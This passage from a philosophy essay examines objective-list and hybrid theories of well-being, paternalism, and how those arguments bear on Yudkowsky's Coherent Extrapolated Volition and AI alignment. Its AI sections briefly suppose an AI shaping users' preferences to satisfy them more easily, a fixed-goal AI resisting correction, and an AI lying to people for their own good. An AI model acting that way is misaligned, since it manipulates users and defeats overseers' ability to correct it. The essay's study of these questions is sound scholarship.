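His list conflicts with the first claim but is consistent with the second. He adds that hedonism also conflicts with the first, because it implies that pleasure benefits an ascetic who does not want it. Reichlin objects that a person's affection for a friend does not show that the friendship satisfies any desire she had. That is true, but the person is at least engaged with her friend, and the complaint was that an objective good might leave her unmoved.

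Arneson can use Fletcher's reply for enjoyment, love and achievement, and it covers both of Samantha's goods. The reply does not cover knowledge, since people can know things they have no interest in knowing. Fletcher leaves knowledge off his list, suggesting that it seems good for people only when it amounts to achieving an intellectual goal or exercising an intellectual virtue. Arneson includes knowledge, so he must accept that a person may have no interest in some of what benefits her.

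Hybrid theories try to rule this out by requiring both objective value and a favourable attitude. In 1984 Parfit suggested that hedonists and list theorists had each seen half of the truth, and that what is good for someone is to have, for example, knowledge or love while strongly wanting it. Susan Wolf says that meaning in life, which she takes to be one part of a good life, arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". Radical versions deny that either the objective good or the attitude has any value alone, while moderate versions give each some value alone and more in combination.

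Hurka argues that the attitude required by hybrid theories is less subjective than it looks. The pleasure must be taken in the worthwhile activity itself, so it is not enough for a man to enjoy chocolate while reading poetry. The pleasure must also suit its object, as pleasure in counting grass does not. Whether an attitude suits its object does not depend on any further attitude of the person who has it. Even painful feelings can be fitting, such as shame at one's own malice. Hurka concludes that the most plausible hybrids join a worthwhile activity to a fitting attitude towards it, and that both are objective goods. He doubts that the combination is worth more than the sum of its parts. If he is right, Arneson can accept most of what attracts people to hybrid theories by adding fitting attitudes to his list.

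William Lauinger's hybrid theory is harder for list theorists to absorb. In *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*, he proposes that a basic good, such as health or friendship, is part of a person's well-being if and only if she desires it. List theorists reply that health is surely good for people who do not care about it. Lauinger answers that there are hardly any such people, because desires for the basic goods are built into human beings. An extreme introvert, for example, may want friendship but fear betrayal or disruption to her routines. He also rejects fantastical examples, which we have no good evidence could happen in a world like ours. He thinks some severely autistic people neither want friendship nor can take part in it, but he argues that nobody benefits from a good she cannot engage in.

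Lauinger would probably say that Samantha wants accomplishment and love like anyone else, and that her theories have merely hidden this from her. He would then agree with Arneson that she benefits from both, but they would still disagree about whether her desires help make these things good for her. Ordinary examples can't settle that if the desires are always present, so Arneson has to use unusual ones. Lauinger's ban on unusual examples seems too strict for a question about explanation, though it is still fair to trust our reactions less as the examples get stranger.

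### Whether the list is arbitrary

Someone who accepts all this may still wonder why these goods belong on the list and others do not. Fletcher replies that all explanation stops somewhere, and that hedonists and desire theorists cannot say much about why pleasure or desire satisfaction is good either. He also suggests testing a list by imagining two people with exactly the same goods, then giving one of them something extra, such as a friendship. If her life now seems better for her, friendship probably belongs on the list. This evidence is defeasible, since people may be responding to the useful effects of friendship.

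Reichlin considers this test insufficient because it relies entirely on intuition. He proposes that the listed goods are all desirable, which he defines by five conditions. Most people desire the thing most of the time. Most people who have it welcome it, even if they did not want it beforehand. It gives lasting satisfaction, which rules out revenge. People can come to appreciate a benefit from it that they had not noticed, and they miss it deeply when they lose it, as often happens with health. His list contains friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health. He is doubtful about pleasure because it seldom lasts, so his criterion may exclude a good that Arneson keeps on his list.

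These conditions look much like facts about what people want and enjoy, but Reichlin denies that he has returned to an informed-desire theory. He relies on the considered judgements of ordinary people instead of the wishes of an ideally rational advisor, and he treats widespread desires as evidence that something is good, not as what makes it good. But if the five conditions are only evidence, they help people find out what belongs on the list without explaining why it belongs there. His explanation appeals to human nature; friendship, he says, is good for us because we are social animals. That may be sound, but it comes from perfectionism, and he wants his theory to stand without any specific perfectionist view. If the conditions instead made things good, Samantha's love would benefit her because most other people want and enjoy love, and it is hard to see why their attitudes should matter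 to her well-being when her own do not. So Reichlin has made the choice of entries less arbitrary, but he has not answered Sumner's question about what makes them good.

### Paternalism and conditional objectivism

The objection with the most practical weight is that an objective list would permit governments to improve people's lives against their will. Fletcher points out that this does not follow, because something may be good for a person without others being permitted to force it on her. Every theory of well-being leaves open whether they are permitted to do so.

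Arneson defends a good deal of paternalism. Joel Feinberg had accepted interference with choices that are not fully voluntary but rejected hard paternalism, which overrides even fully voluntary choices for the person's own good. Arneson replied in 2005 that a voluntary choice can still be plainly unreasonable, like an alert and well-informed driver's refusal to wear a seatbelt. He also imagined a young man who decides to end his life over a trivial disappointment, although he knows he would soon get over it. Arneson thinks others may stop him, because people have a duty to make something worthwhile of an ordinary life. A terminally ill patient in great pain is in a different position, because they have little opportunity left to do so. In a 2018 essay, Arneson added an argument from fairness. People who are bad at choosing tend to have worse lives and stand to gain most from restrictions,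 so a ban on paternalism favours good choosers who are already better off.

By his own account, Arneson was already arguing in 1989, when he still measured welfare by informed preferences, that strict opposition to paternalism is unfair to bad choosers. Any theory on which people can be mistaken about their own good, not only an objective list, gives some reason to interfere with their choices. The objective list extends that reason to people who would refuse a good even with full information.

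Arneson also gives reasons for restraint. Autonomy is plausibly on the list, so when a restriction improves a person's health, her loss of autonomy may outweigh the gain. Laws are imprecise and will restrict many people who need no protection. And publicly marking some people as incompetent makes them feel bad about themselves and less confident that they can manage their lives.

Xian and Mao argue that these grounds bring back the attitudes that Arneson had excluded. Arneson describes an autonomous person as one who pursues and achieves goals that she adopts after reflection, so nobody can be autonomous without endorsing her goals. This charge seems mistaken because it conflates the two claims that Fletcher separated. Endorsement may be part of autonomy, as affection is part of friendship, without being a condition on every other good.

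Their remedy is a theory they call conditional objectivism:

*x is good for S if and only if x is on the objective list and S would not rationally reject x on reflection.*

Indifference does not count as rejection, and a rejection counts only if the person would still hold it without ignorance, cognitive distortion or irrational influences such as adaptive preferences. Samantha's silly aesthetic theory therefore does not reduce the value of her poem. Xian and Mao think the condition matters when people disagree deeply about values. Suppose a state penalizes people who live outside a nuclear family because it believes close relationships are good for them. A woman who understands the alternatives and still rejects the nuclear family can deny that it would be good for her.

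The proposal brings back an informed-attitude test, but only as a veto. Xian and Mao acknowledge that their standard resembles Railton's and Brandt's, but they use it only to remove goods, so the grass-counter cannot make his hobby good for him by wanting it. The veto still revives some old difficulties. The woman whom injustice has damaged beyond repair might reject education or independence after faultless reflection. Xian and Mao could call her rejection a product of adaptive preferences, but they would need a reason other than ignorance or error to call it distorted. The obvious reason is that education and independence are good for her, which is what the test was meant to check.

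They face the same problem with Samantha the Stoic. They dismiss her rejection of love because it rests on a mistaken philosophical belief, yet they also say their standard is purely procedural and does not depend on whether a person's reasons are correct. A Stoic who had studied the arguments carefully would pass a procedural test, and her love would then be worth nothing to her, the verdict Arneson meant his example to discredit.

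Felicity would be an even stronger counterexample to the veto. She has thought hard about well-being and concluded that nothing is good for her, so if her rejection is rational, the veto implies that nothing in her happy life benefits her. Kelley finds that an appeal to full information does not save Dorsey's theory, and much the same reasoning applies here. If full information includes the facts about what is good for her, she will never reject a real good, and the veto will never rule anything out. If it doesn't include those facts, nothing guarantees that it will change her mind.

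It seems better to keep the limits on interference out of the theory of well-being. Arneson can oppose the nuclear-family policy without giving people a veto over what counts as good for them, because his list contains loving relationships, which people find in many kinds of household, and because the penalties would reduce their autonomy. If someone reflects carefully and turns down a real good, we can think both that she is missing something and that nobody may force it on her. Arneson would not always agree that nobody may force it on her, since he accepts hard paternalism.

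## What the objections mean for extrapolated preferences in AI

A very powerful AI that simply gave people what they asked for could do great harm. Its designers would therefore face a practical version of the problem that informed-desire theories try to solve. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should instead act on what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. This proposal (CEV) is similar enough to the theories Arneson rejected that his objections might apply to it too.

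### What CEV extrapolates

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for box B, since he would ask for it if he knew the facts. CEV extends this idea to much harder questions. For each person, the AI would estimate what she would want if she knew more, thought faster, were more the person she wishes she were, and had "grown up farther together" with everyone else. A wish to be a better person can greatly change the result. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it.

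The AI would do this for everyone alive, about six billion people when Yudkowsky was writing, and look for wishes that agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. A wish also counts for less if it is hard to predict (Yudkowsky calls this spread), if it contradicts itself (muddle), or if the actual person could hardly understand it (distance). *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticizes CEV as the purest form of the idea that humanity has a hidden goal for AI to discover and achieve. Yudkowsky allows that there may be nothing humanity wants in this sense, in which case the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

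Yudkowsky describes CEV as an "initial dynamic", a process whose main task is to work out what people would want to replace it with, not to produce a final plan for the world. The replacement might be another AI, a constitution, or no AI at all. He guesses that people would want CEV to give civilization "emergency first aid" without deciding their future for them.

For a single person, the extrapolation looks much like Railton's ideal-advisor formula:

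*S's volition includes x if and only if S would want x if she knew more, thought faster, were more the person she wishes she were, and had grown up farther with others.*

Railton's formula defines what is good for a person, S, whereas the extrapolated-volition formula for AI doesn't mention her good. Her volition is only one of billions of inputs to a decision about what the AI does, and it can include anything she would care about, such as justice or the welfare of strangers. Sobel's *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* describes a similarly broad moral theory, which counts preferences stemming from patriotism or morality as well as those connected with well-being. The extrapolated person also need not be ideal, since she has only undergone certain changes, some of which come from her own ideals.

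This breadth protects CEV from Arneson's objection about desires that do not concern one's own good. An AI deciding what to do about a distant famine should presumably take into account the television viewer's wish to end it. But CEV's output then can't serve as a measure of how well off people are, because someone who would want the AI to give her possessions to strangers may be worse off when it does.

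### Sobel's objections to full information

Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that identifying a person's well-being with her fully informed preferences is unworkable. The LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by crazy88 and a co-author, asks whether Sobel's four main objections also undermine the extrapolation of one person's wishes.

The LessWrong post first takes up the objection that a person has "too many voices". Her outlook changes over time, so she has many idealized versions, and they may disagree. The fully informed version of a woman at 25 might want her to travel, while the one at 60 might want her to have saved the money. Listening to only one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their views requires a way to weigh them against each other. The post accepts that this is equally a problem for extrapolation. It suggests a solution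 inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate versions of the person from different starting times and along different paths of development, and some of these would vote and make deals in a parliament.

The parliament produces an answer without showing that the answer is right. This is a serious weakness in a definition of well-being, because choosing different members would make different things good for the same woman. The choice also matters to an AI because, as crazy88 and the co-author point out, a random selection could lead to "a vote by the mad" if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane. But an AI can decline to decide. Yudkowsky wants it to leave people's options open where their future choices are unpredictable, so it could let the woman make up her own mind about travelling.

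Sobel also claims that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can spoil her judgement of another. An advisor would therefore have to live each life, forget it before starting the next, and then remember them all at the end. Sobel doubts that the advisor could judge the lives fairly, since suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it. He adds that the process might drive her insane. Members of a parliament avoid both problems because none of them has to live more than one life, but then none of them can compare all the lives. crazy88 and the co-author think this might be fatal to a theory of well-being, though perhaps not to an AI that can manage with imperfect comparisons.

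That seems right if the AI provides only first aid. A person can know that she doesn't want to die of malaria without having lived every possible life. The claim is much less convincing if the AI has to choose between whole ways of life. Rosati's doubt that any single advisor could appreciate them all is also relevant there.

Sobel's remaining objection is that an advisor used to perfection might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. She might see an ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and so judge it by how far it falls short of hers. The parliament does not clearly solve this, since its members could share the bias. As a partial safeguard, Yudkowsky suggests giving very distant future selves more power to forbid things than to demand them. If they valued cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody today can understand, the AI should perhaps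 stop people from destroying cheesecake, but it should not fill people's lives with it. By the same rule, it should not kill anyone on the advice of these future selves. Later in the document, however, Yudkowsky is no longer sure that such rules belong in the initial dynamic. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge" who could look at the outcome and switch the AI off before it acts.

### Arneson's objections applied to CEV

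Yudkowsky never mentions Arneson, and neither does the LessWrong post, so applying Arneson's objections to CEV means extending arguments he made about well-being. The hardest case for CEV is the woman whom injustice has damaged beyond repair, who would endorse her narrow desires even after faultless reflection. Each part of the extrapolation leaves her much as she was:

1. If she knew more, she would understand what freedom and education are like, but she still would not want them.
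2. If she thought faster, she would find no mistake in her reasoning to correct.
3. She endorses her desires, so she has no wish to become a different sort of person.
4. Growing up farther with other people might give her new interests, but not if the damage really is beyond repair.

So her extrapolated volition contains the same narrow wishes she started with. By Yudkowsky's measures, these wishes would look unusually trustworthy because they are predictable, consistent and easy to explain to her.

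CEV does not act on the damaged woman's wishes alone, though. Yudkowsky says that infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease might not want what most others would call "rescue". This is one of his reasons for combining everyone's wishes instead of acting on each person's separately. Other people's extrapolated wishes might favour giving the woman an education, and CEV could then do so although nothing in her own volition supports it. Arneson, who defends some paternalism, might well approve.

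But whether CEV helped her would depend on what other people wanted. Yudkowsky admits that as many as 80% of people might remain selfish after extrapolation and outvote the rest. If most people didn't care about her, CEV would leave her as she is. If they did want to help, CEV would get the right result, but probably because they believed, as Arneson does, that education was good for her whether she wanted it or not.

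Yudkowsky has a reply to the complaint that people might agree on the wrong things. When someone suggested that a few people's vision might be a better goal than the collective one, he answered that an AI can learn which goal is better only by looking at people, and that the extrapolation has to start "from the foothills" of their current selves. This is a fair point about where an AI gets its information, but it does not show that people's extrapolated wishes would be for anything worthwhile.

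Arneson's pill, which replaces demanding desires with easy ones, is a more immediate problem for ordinary AI products than for CEV. An AI that is rewarded for satisfying preferences has an incentive to make them easier to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through interaction, so satisfaction alone cannot distinguish an AI that respects those preferences from one that shapes them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) likewise denies that satisfying an induced preference amounts to flourishing. CEV starts from people as they are before the AI acts, which gives some protection. But *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a billion people now use AI systems every month, so anyone who ran CEV today would be extrapolating from preferences that other AI systems may already have influenced.

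### Constituting the good or giving evidence of it

The force of Arneson's objection depends on whether extrapolated wishes are supposed to make things good or only help to show what is good. The first, constitutive reading is the subjectivism he attacks. An objectivist can accept the second, evidential reading, since people who are well informed and think clearly may be better at recognizing what is worth having. On this reading, Enoch's comparison with checking a watch supports idealization, because there is a correct answer that better-informed wishes can get closer to.

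Yudkowsky's document fits either reading. He says he can only take the answer his extrapolated self would give "and call it the right answer", but also that CEV has "no moral authority" and that he might disagree with it. The LessWrong post favours the evidential reading, on which extrapolation helps an AI find out with reasonable accuracy what is of value to someone. Replying to crazy88 and the co-author, Yudkowsky stressed that programmers need a procedure that a computer can at least approximate. He compared telling an AI to do what is good to telling a chess program to make good moves.

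The evidential reading allows an AI to discount some people's wishes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI is 90% confident that education is good for people, and it meets an informed person who is indifferent to it. If 5% of informed people would be indifferent to education if it were good, and 50% if it were not, the AI's confidence should fall to about 47%. But if injustice has left this person unable to want education, she would be indifferent whether or not it were good, so her indifference is no evidence and the AI should remain 90% confident.

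To reason like this, the AI has to know that her indifference results from damage. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is difficult. When people's preferences adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones, so the AI cannot choose between them by asking which are better informed. The paper concludes that informed preferences are only a partial solution. The AI would also need some view about which changes in people's values are legitimate, and it is hard to see how it could form one without any beliefs about what is good for people. An AI will also act the same way on either reading unless something can overrule the extrapolated wishes.

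### Writing a list of goods into an AI

One alternative is to program the AI to promote the items on an objective list. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which shares its main title with Yudkowsky's earlier paper, Tarleton (2010) warns that programming in any specific normative theory would face serious philosophical and ethical difficulties.

Someone would have to choose the list, and Yudkowsky thinks programmers have no special right to do so. He asks readers to imagine terrorists writing the AI, and then to follow the advice they would want those terrorists to follow. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) provides a less dramatic example, a benchmark that scores AI systems on how well they support human flourishing. The benchmark draws mainly on Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, with additions from the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. It includes a spiritual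 dimension, which Arneson's list probably would not.

The AI would also need to weight goods such as enjoyment and achievement against each other, and Arneson regards weighting as an unsolved problem. Suppose one policy would give a person 10 units of enjoyment and 2 of achievement, and another would give her 4 and 7. With equal weights, the first policy scores higher, by 12 to 11. If achievement counts double, the second scores higher, by 18 to 14. If an AI made such choices for billions of people, a single disputed weight could change how most of them live.

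If the list is wrong, the mistake may be permanent, because an AI built to maximize a fixed goal would resist attempts to change that goal. Yudkowsky expects any short list to leave out much of what people care about, so an AI might keep everyone safe but sacrifice their liberty. He guesses that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

These are good reasons not to build a fixed list into a powerful AI, but they don't count against Arneson's theory. Someone who thinks people can be mistaken about what is good has good reason to want an AI whose goals they can correct. CEV also leaves choices to its programmers, who must decide whose wishes count and how to extrapolate them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks who should decide what goes on an objective list, but also warns that assistants built to satisfy desires may more easily pursue "spurious objectives".

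### Recent alternatives to satisfying preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to treat preferences as evidence about people's values, not as the target of alignment. They distinguish preferences about one's own welfare from preferences that take everything into account, including morality and law. For instance, most users might enjoy an AI that writes out copyrighted stories and still think on reflection that it should not. They argue that an AI should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the AI should help negotiate them. They do not cite Arneson, and although their proposal fits the evidential reading of preferences, it relies on fair agreement instead of an objective list of goods.

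Laukkonen and colleagues come closer to addressing Arneson's concerns. They want AI to support human flourishing, and they note that users may prefer flattery to truth. They decline to choose between pleasure, desire satisfaction, objective goods and virtue, and they do not assume that people's ideas of flourishing would converge, as proponents of CEV hope. To avoid paternalism, they let users and communities decide what the AI should aim at. This works well for someone who wants help living up to her own ideals, but does little for the woman with irreversible damage, who would ask for help with the narrow desires she already has.

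The most direct criticism of CEV comes from Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, who call it "volitional all the way down" because what humanity would want remains the test of what is correct. They would have AI aim at competence within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. If extrapolated humanity approved of lying to people for their own good, an AI following CEV would lie, while their AI would not. Their criticism resembles Arneson's, but they do not cite him, and they describe their standards as objective about means and not about ends. Accuracy and honesty help people achieve almost any goal, whereas Arneson's list says which things are worth having for their own sake. Their AI would tell the damaged woman the truth about education, but if she turned education down, it would have no reason to think she was missing anything.
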